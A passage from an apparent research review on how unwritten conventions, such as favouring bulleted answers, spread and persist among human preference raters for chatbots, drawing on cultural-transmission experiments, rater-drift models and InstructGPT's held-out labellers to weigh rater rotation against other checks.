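Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, used Sherif's illusion of a moving light. Without prompting, people estimated that the light moved about four inches. The experimenters then placed confederates in the groups to pose as ordinary participants and call out 15 or 16 inches. New participants replaced the confederates one at a time. The replacements continued after the last confederate had left, so later newcomers could learn the exaggerated norm only from earlier newcomers.

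Later accounts differ in emphasis. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that significant traces of the norm remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, where a generation is the period between one replacement and the next. MacNeil and Sherif describe the same results as a sharp decay. Both descriptions can be right, since estimates could fall quickly and still stay above four inches for a while. Jacobs and Campbell thought each newcomer judged slightly lower than the people who had taught them, then passed the lower figure on.

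Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest conditions to sustain the norm indefinitely, but the number of confederates, from one to three, made little clear difference. According to Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Jacobs and Campbell concluded from this that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, so any belief that lasts must have some value of its own. If that were true of rater pools, ordinary turnover would eventually eliminate pointless conventions.

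In a 1977 experiment, Zucker repeated the study with instructions that stressed membership of an organisation, and Mesoudi and Whiten report that newcomers then copied the norm more faithfully. A new rater is also joining an organisation, and may easily mistake a colleague's habit for company policy.

### Twelve inches or eighteen

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell had planted a norm that nobody could believe. The planted estimates were far too high and stayed within one inch, whereas a group's natural estimates spread over about seven. So MacNeil and Sherif planted two norms, each seven inches wide, one much less extreme than the other.

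The experiment used groups of four male high school students who didn't know each other. In each generation, every student called out 30 estimates. The group then took a five-minute break, during which one member left and a newcomer replaced him. Each group began with three confederates and one ordinary student, and one confederate left in each of the first three breaks. Eight generations of ordinary students followed.

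In the milder condition, the confederates gave estimates from 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12. In the extreme condition, they gave estimates from 15 to 21, centred on 18. Groups without confederates settled at an average of roughly 4 to 5 inches.

| Generation | 12-inch norm: average estimate | 12-inch norm: within planted range | 18-inch norm: average estimate | 18-inch norm: within planted range |
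|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a confederate | 11.8 | 97% | 16.9 | 79% |
| 1st without | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4th | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 8th | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

In the fourth generation without confederates, 72% of estimates were still within the milder range and 5% were within the extreme one. This exaggerates the difference, because a 9-inch estimate counts as following the milder norm although it isn't far above what students might say anyway. A fairer comparison uses the distance from 4.6 inches, the final average in the groups that never had confederates. The milder norm began 7.4 inches above that average and was still 5.3 inches above it in the fourth generation. The extreme norm began 13.4 inches above it and had fallen to 3.6 inches above. So about 70% of the milder exaggeration survived, compared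 with about a quarter of the extreme one. The groups that had learned the milder norm were now further from the 4.6-inch average than those that had learned the extreme one.

At least one student in the fourth generation may have heard a confederate. MacNeil and Sherif say only that one experienced member left each time. If they chose that member at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the three students who had sat with confederates was still in the room. If the longest-serving student left each time, all three would have gone by then.

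Each condition also had two replications, so only 22 ordinary students passed through the groups with each planted norm. Three of the four members stayed from one generation to the next, so one stubborn student could have kept his group's average high for some time. The contrast between the norms is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could easily have been different.

### How much did newcomers absorb?

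The model of rotation from the previous section can turn these averages into a rough estimate of transmission. Let $c$ now be the number of inches by which a group's average exceeds 4.6. With the confederates gone and no new drift, each replacement should give

$$c_{\text{next}} = [1-r(1-s)]\,c$$

The replacement rate $r$ is 0.25, because one member in four left each time. Between the first and eighth generations without confederates, the excess fell from 6.6 to 2.7 inches for the milder norm and from 11.3 to 1.9 for the extreme one. Assuming a steady rate of decline, that gives:

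| | 12-inch norm | 18-inch norm |
|---|---|---|
| Excess remaining after each replacement | 88% | 78% |
| Generations to lose half the excess | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Share absorbed by newcomers ($s$) | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |

This fit is a new calculation from the published averages, and MacNeil and Sherif didn't use the model. The fit suggests that newcomers adopted about half of the norm they found plausible and very little of the one they didn't.

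The model doesn't fit the extreme norm well, though. Even if newcomers absorb nothing, replacing a quarter of a group can remove only 25% of the excess each time. The extreme groups lost 25%, then 29%, then 40% in their first three replacements, so the students who stayed must have lowered their estimates too. From the fourth generation on, both norms faded at about the same rate, losing half of the remaining excess in roughly four generations. So $s$ probably isn't a fixed property of a norm. Students seem to have resisted most when the group's estimates were furthest from what they saw for themselves.

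The experiment also had no group that kept the same members after the confederates left. Some of the decline might have happened even if no one had been replaced, in which case newcomers picked up more of the convention than the fit suggests.

If the same values of $s$ applied to a pool of 40 raters that replaces four a month, a plausible convention would take over 13 months to lose half its strength, and an implausible one about seven. This extrapolates far from the experiment, in which each generation consisted of 30 estimates and a short break. A rater spends weeks with her colleagues, so she has more time to learn their habits and to object to them.

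### What newcomers bring instead

The light in these experiments never moved, so the correct answer was always zero. Replacing members brought the groups back towards an illusion that nearly everyone shares, so further replacement would not have brought them to zero.

A rater pool has the same problem if its guideline is to favor short answers but recruits arrive with a mild preference for long ones. Rotation could weaken a stronger preference that the pool has developed, but only to the level of the recruits' own.

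These results also suggest that rotation is worst at removing conventions that seem plausible. A newcomer to a pool that marks down any answer containing a semicolon will probably find the rule bizarre and ask where it came from. She is less likely to question a pool that treats bullets as a sign of thoroughness, because she may already half believe that herself. Rotation should therefore be best at removing conventions that a manager could have spotted without it.

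MacNeil and Sherif give a real example of an odd custom that didn't last. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" After a year of war, only a few old-timers still did. The custom must have sounded strange to the civilians who joined, but they also arrived in enormous numbers, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the custom's implausibility and how much to the very high replacement rate.

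### Easy habits and laborious ones

A convention can last even if nobody would naturally have chosen it. In *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture*, Weick and Gilfillan (1971) had groups of three play a game in which each person picked a number from 0 to 10. The players couldn't communicate, and their numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. They gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and explained the group's procedure to every newcomer.

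MacNeil and Sherif report that the groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. The groups with easy procedures kept them for all 11 generations. These procedures were good ways to play, but their only advantage over equally easy alternatives was that the groups already used them. This counts against a strong reading of Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion.

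The result is worrying for developers because some of the habits they'd like to keep take effort. Checking whether acetone-smelling sourdough is really contaminated may take a rater several minutes, while picking the bulleted answer takes about a second. If raters behave like the players in this game, turnover will wear away the habit of checking sooner than the preference for bullets. Adding the habit to the guideline may not preserve it, since the experimenters explained the complicated procedures to every newcomer and the groups abandoned them anyway. A developer would probably also have to give raters enough paid time to check.

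### Red cards and blue cards

Newcomers in the light experiments had to infer the norm from other people's estimates, but in a working pool, colleagues can tell them what it is. Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) studied the effects of this kind of instruction in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*.

Groups of four students solved anagrams for money and had to agree each time on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram earned each student 10 cents and a blue one earned 25, but after a blue one the group had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red earned about 10 cents a minute, while blue earned about 6 with a three-minute wait and 12.5 with a one-minute wait. Every 12 minutes, the longest-serving student left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations.

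With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Group members started instructing newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. Most of what they said was accurate, but about 10% of the rules they gave were false in sessions with a two- or three-minute wait, compared with 4% in sessions with a one-minute wait. Some students, for instance, exaggerated the wait, which made the group's preference for red look even more sensible. Baum and colleagues suggest that this may have helped win newcomers over quickly, though they didn't record whether newcomers resisted.

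A new rater could learn a reasonable habit for an invented reason. A colleague might tell her that "the client rejects anything over 300 words" when the client had only complained once about a rambling answer. She would then have no way of knowing when the habit stopped making sense.

Groups could also keep a habit that cost them money. In two pilot sessions with a two-minute wait, the students kept choosing blue, even though it paid slightly less than red in the long run. The experimenter eventually made them choose red a few times, but they usually failed to notice that no wait followed and went straight back to blue. If people can miss a difference that affects their own pay within minutes, raters are unlikely to notice that a convention makes a chatbot slightly worse months later.

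The students had an unusually strong reason to teach, because they couldn't earn anything until the newcomer agreed with them. Baum and colleagues think veterans might teach less if everyone could choose their own anagrams. Most raters judge alone, so they may teach less too, except when they have to resolve a disagreement in a consensus meeting.

### What stays behind

A convention can also survive in things that a rotation schedule doesn't change. For example, much of English spelling comes from Norman-French scribes who wrote down English sounds using French rules, according to MacNeil and Sherif. The scribes are long dead, but dictionaries and schools still pass on their spellings.

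Nobody seems to have traced a convention through a real pool's files and staff in this way, but veterans who train newcomers are the most obvious candidates for passing one on. A developer may rotate a veteran off labelling and count her as replaced while she still trains every new group. An experiment by Schotter and Sopher, which Mesoudi and Whiten describe, suggests her explanations matter. Successive pairs of players earned money only if both chose the same option. Pairs who received advice from the previous pair settled into long periods of stable agreement, while pairs who saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs kept changing. A trainer who says "pick the bulleted one, it's clearer" may therefore do more to preserve a convention than a spreadsheet of old labels.

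People can still learn a convention from examples alone. Many organisations train people with a bank of past cases and approved answers. The nearest experimental evidence on how that works comes from Caldwell and Eve, who asked people to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Each builder saw only photographs of the two previous towers in their chain and never met the people who had built them. The experimenter had built the first two towers in each chain, using either a square frame or a tripod.

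Half the chains wrongly believed that their towers would have to survive structural tests before being measured. In those chains, the third, fourth and fifth builders still copied features of the original design more than chance would predict, although they had never seen the original photographs. In the other chains, no such copying was detectable by that stage. The square frame was worse than the tripod but persisted about as well. In the chains that expected tests, late builders who had inherited the square frame averaged 37 centimetres, compared with 49 for those who had inherited the tripod.

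The chains were only five people long, but the finding is relevant because raters often don't know how hidden checks will score their work. Copying an approved example is the safe choice for them, as copying a tower that had apparently passed its tests was for the builders.

A small change to the model shows why a carrier like this is such a problem for rotation. Suppose newcomers learn from an example bank that contains a convention at a fixed strength $k$, instead of learning from the current pool. They take on a share $s$ of it, and nobody drifts afterwards. Then

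$$c_{\text{next}} = (1-r)\,c + r\,s\,k$$

and the pool settles at $c = sk$. The replacement rate has dropped out of the answer. If the examples hold a preference for bullets at strength 2 and newcomers absorb half of it, the pool ends up at strength 1, where raters pick bullets 73% of the time. Replacing raters faster only gets the pool there sooner. Rotation could even make a pool worse, if its current members had a weaker preference for bullets than the examples do.

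Newcomers also learn an old convention from old gold items if they get feedback on them, because the feedback on a failed item shows them how last year's pool would have labeled it. They can also learn the convention from an adjudicator's rulings for as long as she stays.

AI graders may become the most persistent means of passing on a convention. Suppose a developer trains a grader on last year's preference labels, then uses it to suggest answers to new raters or to flag those who disagree with it. Even if the raters who wrote those labels have all left, the grader exposes every newcomer to their preferences on every item, whereas a human trainer works with a newcomer for perhaps a week. Schroeder and colleagues found that workers often adopted a model's suggested labels. If the developer then trains the next grader on the new labels, the convention could pass from one grader to the next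 even after every rater has been replaced. This is a prediction, since that experiment didn't train a new model on the workers' answers.

### Would changing partners help?

Wildman's experiment did not settle whether reshuffling partners would weaken private habits or spread one habit to everyone. Experiments on language suggest that reshuffling would spread one habit.

In a 1994 study by Garrod and Doherty, pairs of players described positions in a maze to each other. Players who kept changing partners within one community came to share one way of describing the maze, while isolated pairs developed different ways. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, found something similar in online groups. Two players at a time saw a picture of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. They had no information about the wider group and no reward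 for agreeing with it. When players could meet only a few fixed neighbours, different parts of the group tended to keep different names. When the software drew partners at random from the whole group, everyone came to use the same name.

For a developer, several small conventions may be better than one big one. In the earlier model, quality has a variance of 1, convention 0.5 and individual readings 0.5. If ten raters work in five fixed pairs, each with its own unrelated convention, the conventions partly cancel out and the ten-rater average has a correlation of 0.93 with quality. If reshuffling turns the five conventions into one, the correlation falls to 0.80. The manager who ordered the reshuffle would probably still think it had worked, because agreement between raters from different pairs rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

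Raters may converge more slowly than the players in the maze and naming games did. Those games rewarded players for coordinating, and the naming game had no correct answers because players were naming strangers' faces. Preference raters have a guideline to follow, and many don't need to match their coworkers. The pools most like the games are those that pay raters for agreeing or make them settle their differences in meetings.

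Some evidence also suggests that people who move between groups take their old habits with them. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1955 experiment by Rose and Felton in which groups discussed what they saw in ink blots. Closed groups came up with more new interpretations than groups that often swapped members, where people who moved could repeat what they had said in their previous group.

Newcomers might resist a convention better if they arrive together. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a minority could consistently overturn an established convention once it made up about a quarter of the group. In a pool of 40, that would be ten raters, while a 10% monthly schedule brings in four. But the minority in that experiment were confederates who never gave in. Ordinary recruits will compromise, especially if their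 pay depends on it, so a developer would probably need more than ten.

Separate annotator pools may still develop the same conventions. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (2021), Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola asked online groups to sort ambiguous images into categories. Small groups produced very different systems, but large groups arrived at similar ones without any contact with each other. Two vendors with hundreds of raters each could therefore develop the same preference for bullet points independently, and a developer comparing their labels would see no difference.

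## How can shared convention be told apart from real calibration?

The most direct way to tell them apart is to have people outside the pool judge the same items, because agreement inside the pool can rise by the same amount whether raters have learned the guideline or each other's habits.

*Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (2026) shows how this ambiguity arises. Three raters scored the correctness of AI outputs for ten weeks. They began by scoring 20 items together and refining their shared definitions. If their agreement later fell below a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, they met and settled on one score for each disputed item. Those meetings may have corrected mistakes or taught the raters one another's habits, and alpha would be much the same in both cases. A fourth rater with the written rubric but no access to the meetings could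 have helped distinguish the two effects.

Wildman's comparison of partners with strangers used the same idea. A fuller test would compare four groups, but no developer seems to have published one for preference labels.

### Four groups, one set of items

Suppose a developer suspects that its pool favours bullets. It asks four groups to judge the same pairs of answers:

- veterans, who have worked in the pool for months
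- newcomers, whom the veterans have trained in the usual way
- a fresh panel, whose members have had no contact with the pool and work from the written guideline alone
- experts in the subject of the answers, such as bakers for the sourdough question

The developer should recruit the newcomers and the fresh panel together, then randomly assign people to each group. Any large difference between the groups should then come from the training. The comparison with veterans is weaker, because people who stayed in the pool may have liked bullet points from the start.

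In most of the test pairs, the two answers should have identical content, one in bullets and the other in prose, and the developer should randomise which comes first. Other pairs should have a checkable right answer. The developer should also include pairs that the pool labelled in its first weeks, and keep the original labels for comparison. All the test pairs should look like ordinary work, because raters may behave differently if they recognise a test, as Taplin and Reid's students did on announced check days.

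The fresh panel still needs some training. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes how an exam-scoring project trained its recruits, some of them remotely. They studied a rubric and sample responses for each score, and the remote recruits watched scripted videos. All recruits then practised with feedback and had to score at least one of two ten-response sets with 70% accuracy.

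Scripted videos suit a fresh panel because no veteran can add a private rule halfway through. But someone outside the pool should choose the sample responses, since old examples could pass on the convention. The qualifying test should also be longer, because a recruit guessing at random between A and B would score seven or more out of ten on at least one of two attempts about 31% of the time.

### Reading the results

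The table shows how often each group might choose bullets when the content is identical. Real results will be messier.

| Veterans | Trained newcomers | Fresh panel | Experts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | The pool is passing on an unwritten convention |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Veterans have a preference that newcomers haven't adopted |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | The pool has learned something useful that the guideline omits |
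| 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | The guideline or common taste leads non-experts to choose bullets |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Nearly everyone prefers bullets |

If trained newcomers match the veterans but the fresh panel doesn't, the newcomers must have learned something that isn't in the guideline. It could have come from a trainer's remark, an example bank or feedback on gold items. The developer could look for the source by, for instance, training some newcomers without the example bank.

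If only the veterans prefer bullets, rotation should work well, because newcomers aren't absorbing the preference. If the experts agree with the pool, rotation might remove a useful habit, so the developer should consider adding the preference to the guideline. But the experts' support is weaker evidence on questions outside their field. A baker can tell whether advice about a sourdough starter is right, but may know no more than anyone else about bullets.

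The test can also estimate transmission, the share of a convention that newcomers absorb. Suppose veterans choose bullets 75% of the time, trained newcomers 65% and the fresh panel 50%. On the reward model's scale, these preferences have strengths of about 1.1, 0.62 and 0, so the newcomers have absorbed about 56% of the convention.

Old pairs help separate a change in the raters from a change in the chatbot. If veterans chose bullets on 60% of the old pairs at the time and choose them on 75% of the same pairs now, the raters have changed, because the answers are the same. But if the fresh panel chooses bullets on 50% of the old pairs and 65% of the new ones, the chatbot has probably become better at formatting its bulleted answers, and some of the increase in how often the pool chooses bullets has nothing to do with convention.

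### What if the fresh panel is just less skilled?

The fresh panel may disagree with the veterans because it has less practice, and the pairs with checkable answers give some evidence on this. If veterans get 90% of them right and the fresh panel gets 88%, a general lack of skill is a poor explanation for a 25-point gap on bullets. If the fresh panel gets only 70%, lack of practice may explain the gap, and the panel needs more training before anyone interprets it. Even equal scores wouldn't rule out a difference in skill, because spotting a false claim about yeast takes a different skill from noticing that a reply sounds condescending.

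The developer can also write down the suspected rule, such as "if two answers have the same content, prefer the bulleted one", give it to a random half of the fresh panel, and test both halves on new pairs. If the half with the rule now chooses bullets 75% of the time and the other half stays at 50%, the panel lacked knowledge of the rule rather than the ability to apply it.

This retest doesn't show that the rule is good, since people could also learn a bad rule, such as rejecting every answer with a semicolon. If the written rule doesn't close the gap, the developer may have guessed the wrong rule, or the veterans may have a skill that takes practice and is hard to put into words. The experts' judgements matter most in that case.

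Groups may also disagree because they are answering different questions. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" didn't make clear whose standard raters should use. Veterans might have learned to choose what the client wants, while the fresh panel chooses what it likes. If so, adding a sentence to the guideline that specifies whose standard to use could remove much of the disagreement.

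All this assumes that the developer already suspects a particular rule. If it doesn't, it can have veterans and the fresh panel label ordinary pairs, read the ones they disagree on most, and guess what rule the veterans are following. It should then test the guess on different pairs, because some of the original disagreements will be due to chance, and reusing them would make almost any guess look better than it is.

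### How many labels does the test need?

The smaller the difference, the more labels it takes to detect. If two groups choose bullets with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard formula for the number of independent labels from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

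Labels from the same rater aren't independent, because a rater who likes bullet points tends to choose them again. If each rater supplies 80 labels with a correlation of 0.02 between them, the design effect is $1 + 79 \times 0.02$, or 2.58, so the developer needs 2.58 times as many labels as independent labeling would require for the same precision.

| Difference to detect | Independent labels per group | Labels per group at 80 per rater | Raters per group |
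|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 55% | 1,562 | 4,030 | 51 |
| 50% against 60% | 385 | 993 | 13 |
| 50% against 75% | 55 | 142 | 2 |

A strong convention is therefore easy to find, although two raters are too few to represent a group, regardless of the formula's result. A five-point difference is much harder to find but can still matter. It corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 on the reward model's scale, and reinforcement learning could magnify that difference.

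A pool of 40 can't supply 51 veterans. If it has 20 veterans, and each group consists of 20 raters who give 80 labels each, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about eight points. Raising the workload to 200 labels per rater lowers that only to about seven points, so adding raters would help more than adding labels.

The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption, since there seems to be no published figure for labels from the same preference rater. If the correlation were 0.1, detecting a five-point difference would take about 13,900 labels from 174 raters in each group. A developer should run a small pilot to estimate the correlation before paying for the full test.

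### Marking old answers again

Exam boards can use old scripts to check whether marking standards have changed. They mix scripts from an earlier year into this year's marking, hide the original marks and compare the two sets of marks. If this year's marks are lower, marking has probably become stricter.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* shows why it helps to use identical material. The study added filmed performances to the series of live ones that examiners scored in clinical exams. The live scores showed no significant linear trend, but examiners who saw a film late in the sequence scored it 1.3 points (6.2%) lower than examiners who saw the same film early. The difference was small and arose within a single exam, but a change in the performance can't explain it, because the film was the same. In the live scores alone, differences between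 students could easily have hidden this effect.

A second coder can find drift too. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, examiners had to pass a calibration test before they coded the videos. Another trained examiner later coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first results. Comparing the two made it obvious that the observer who coded brushing movements had drifted.

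Retesting doesn't always reveal a problem. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* tested 315 practitioners who used a scale for rating how well children function. The average correlation between their total scores and a fixed standard was 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. The standard came from outside their group, so the practitioners couldn't have raised these correlations just by agreeing with each other.

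These figures are reassuring, but only 193 people had results for the third year, and those who dropped out may have performed worse. The tests were also part of recertification, so practitioners presumably tried hard. The correlation would have stayed the same if everyone had started rating every child two points higher.

Some projects retest raters on material they have already rated. *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a moving seat for children with a form of cerebral palsy, has assessors rate their original training videos again at the end. This method is simple, but assessors may remember the videos and the correct scores. A preference rater is less likely to remember one pair among thousands, especially if nothing marks it as a repeat.

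Rescoring old pairs can only detect changes since they were first scored. If the pool already preferred bullet points then, it will give the pairs the same labels again and appear stable, though a fresh panel can still expose the preference.

### Following each rater's severity

If many raters score different material at different times, a statistical model can estimate how strict each of them is. These models come mostly from essay marking. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* reports strong evidence that some essay raters are substantially harsher or more lenient than others.

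The most widely used is the many-facet Rasch model. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes versions that let severity change over time. For a single essay question, the basic version is equivalent to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)} = 1.7\,(\theta_j-\beta_{rt}-d_k)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the ability of student $j$, $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of rater $r$ in period $t$, and $d_k$ is the difficulty of moving from score $k-1$ to score $k$. Suppose a student's ability is 0.5 and $d_k$ is zero. A rater with a severity of zero chooses the higher of the two scores 70% of the time. If her severity rises to 0.5, she chooses it only 50% of the time.

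Older versions of the model estimate a rater's severity separately in each period. Uto instead assumes that a rater's severity is probably close to what it was in the previous period, since earlier studies found that raters tend to stay steady or change gradually. Uto's model also estimates how much each rater tends to move between periods, so a manager can see who is drifting without comparing dozens of figures.

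A shared convention is harder to detect, because the model depends only on the difference between ability and severity. If every rater becomes stricter by 0.5 and every student improves by 0.5, the scores stay the same. To separate a change in severity from a change in ability, an analyst must assume that students in different periods are equally able on average, or link the periods with something that hasn't changed. Developers can't safely make the first assumption about a chatbot they are trying to improve.

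Exam programmes often link two tests through raters and tasks that appear in both. But *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that raters' characteristics often change between tests, and that a task's difficulty can change too, for example once people have seen it. Old pairs of answers make a better link than old raters, as long as the facts in those answers aren't out of date.

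Severity cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so for preference labels a developer could replace it with a preference for a particular feature:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = q_A-q_B+b_{rt}f$$

The $q$ terms are the answers' quality, and $b_{rt}$ is how strongly one rater prefers bullets in period $t$. The value of $f$ is 1 if only A has bullets, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. When the two answers have identical content, the $q$ terms cancel and the labels show the preference directly. This adaptation only detects preferences for features that someone has thought to include, and it doesn't show whether users share those preferences.

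The timing of a change in raters' labels may help identify its cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who were looking for the effects of stress, suggest checking whether raters' labels shift together around events such as a guideline update. A developer could run the same check around rulings made in chat. If most raters' preference for bullets jumps in the week after a researcher praises a bulleted answer in the channel, the ruling is a likely cause. A jump that coincides with a new version of the chatbot may instead reflect a change in the answers themselves.

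### InstructGPT's held-out labellers

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the few published tests of whether a reward model predicts the choices of labellers it wasn't trained on. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labellers 69.6% of the time.

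The small drop is good evidence against one kind of problem, strong tastes particular to each group. If the groups had differed in that way, a model trained on four of them should have done much worse on the fifth. Most of what the reward models learned therefore applied across the whole pool.

That shared part could still include a convention. All five groups had passed the same screening and used the same instructions and chat room. If a remark in the chat room had persuaded everyone to prefer bullets, the model would have learned the preference from four groups and predicted it correctly in the fifth.

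OpenAI also had a separate group closer to a fresh panel, whose members had supplied no training labels and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did, so the improvement wasn't just a matter of the original pool's taste. But InstructGPT was so much better that a formatting preference would hardly have affected the result.

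The separate group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. High agreement evidently doesn't require screening or long involvement in a project, though the two groups may have judged items of different difficulty. A more useful test would have been to have the separate group rank the outputs that the training labellers had ranked, then check how well the reward model predicted the separate group's choices.

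### When is a convention a mistake?

Even a clear result from the four groups doesn't show who is right. That depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or holding authority. He recommends choosing a role for each kind of question.

For style, he mainly favours extension, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot talks. The designers should therefore replace the domain experts in the test. If the pool prefers bullets and the designers want prose, the convention is an error and the designers can overrule it. If the designers like bullets too, the convention matches what they want, although they would be wise to write it down.

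Whether a medication dose is correct is a matter of fact, so a convention of trusting the more confident answer is a mistake if it leads raters to approve wrong doses, whatever the designers think. The experts for these judgments should be pharmacists or doctors, and the items with checkable answers matter most.

Offensiveness labels are different because they are evidence of what a community thinks. A pharmacist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether to quote a rude song lyric, so the comparison group should be a representative sample of that community. If 40% of the community finds the lyric offensive, but 90% of the pool does after raters have influenced one another, the pool is wrong about the community even though no individual's opinion is mistaken. Coyne advises against using agreement or gold items to validate these labels, because real disagreement is part of what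 the developer wants to measure.

It makes sense to give raters the authority to decide some political questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. They can settle the matter without claiming to have found the correct answer, so disagreement with a panel of experts doesn't make their convention an error. But Coyne thinks their authority depends on their being a random or representative group, and on the company agreeing to be bound by their decisions. He also argues that raters lose the independence this authority requires if they are selected for agreeing with the designers or trained to match worked examples.

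It's less clear what to conclude when a representative group develops a convention by talking among themselves. Legislatures and juries also talk before deciding, and few people think this makes their decisions illegitimate. By that reasoning, a convention seems acceptable if it came out of an open debate, but not if it spread because two people dominated the chat channel. The four-group test would give the same result in both cases, so the developer would have to read the channel to find out which had happened.

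## What does rotation cost, and what else could do the job?

When a developer rotates raters, it loses experienced people and a steady standard, and it has to spend time training replacements. Some raters also lose income. Studies of essay marking suggest that newcomers can catch up quickly, but evidence from company auditing, where some countries require rotation by law, suggests that quality can dip for years. Several alternatives each address a different cause of convergence, but few have been tested much on preference labels.

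### The case for leaving a pool alone

An experienced rater knows things that nobody has written down. For example, she may have learned to look up sourdough problems before choosing an answer, and her replacement may not do the same. The internal annotators that Rosenthal and colleagues studied at IBM also needed a lot of contact with the researchers before their test conversations were hard enough.

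In some subjects, replacements are scarce and expensive. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour through Mercor. If each new dermatologist spends two eight-hour days on practice items, the developer pays up to $4,000 before she produces a usable label. Replacing one member of a ten-person panel every month would require finding 12 new dermatologists a year and cost up to $48,000 for their practice time alone.

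A stable pool also makes it easier to compare chatbots over time. Suppose raters prefer a chatbot to a fixed older version 60% of the time in March and 65% in June. If the same people did both comparisons, the chatbot has probably improved. Their taste for bullet points wouldn't matter much, as long as it stayed constant and the chatbot used bullet points as often as before. If half the raters are new, the rise might only reflect the new raters' taste.

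This is a good reason to keep a stable panel for measuring progress, but a weaker reason to keep one for training data, because a reward model learns the pool's preference for bullets whether or not that preference changes. A developer could rotate the raters who supply training labels and keep a small separate group for tracking the chatbot.

### How far behind are newcomers?

In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 people without substantial marking experience from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. Each scored 20 practice essays on a scale of 1 to 6 and saw the correct score after each one. This took 32 minutes on average, with no trainer or discussion.

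Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored another 100 essays. Attali compared them with 16 professional raters who had been scoring the same kind of essay for at least nine months.

| | New raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the "true" score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Share of variance from differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Share from some raters being harsher than others | 5% | 10% |
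| Share left unexplained | 34% | 27% |

The new raters did clearly worse on the first measure, but that measure favored the experienced raters because the "true" score was the average of their own scores. Attali also compared both groups' scores with the students' results on a reading and reasoning test and found no significant difference between the groups.

The veterans matched each other better without matching the test better, which a convention among them could explain. Their scores also followed essay length more closely than the newcomers' did. This surprised Attali, who expected weaker raters to rely more on length. Other results suggest that any such convention was small. The veterans had also scored a second essay by each student. A general habit such as rewarding length should have made their scores for the two essays match especially well, but they matched no better than the newcomers'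 scores did. In a further analysis, the correlation between what the two groups were measuring was estimated at 0.98.

Earlier studies that Attali cites also found small differences. In one from 1998, eight inexperienced raters were less consistent than eight experienced ones before training and about as consistent afterward. In another, some novices stood out at first, but the difference disappeared within months. But training seems necessary. When 53 people from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale without training, every essay received at least five different scores.

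Attali's training was cheap. He paid each trainee $6, which comes to $16 for each person who passed. But 30 of the 48 failed, and a developer who needs dermatologists can't reject more than half of them. Preference labels also cover far more subjects than the single essay question in his experiment.

The type of scale may matter too. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2011 finding that novices and experienced raters differed less in severity when they scored separate features than when they gave one overall score. A developer who rotates annotators often could therefore ask newcomers to judge accuracy, tone and length separately before choosing the response they prefer.

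Training newcomers on the old pool's answers may get them up to speed quickly but also pass on more of the old convention, which is a drawback for rotation. Attali's trainees learned from scores that the veterans had set, so half an hour of feedback could have taught them the veterans' habits along with the standard.

### Auditors who have to leave

An auditor who has checked a company's accounts for twenty years knows the business well, but may also have become friendly with the managers or stopped questioning familiar figures. Some regulators therefore require companies to periodically change their audit firm or the partner who leads the audit.

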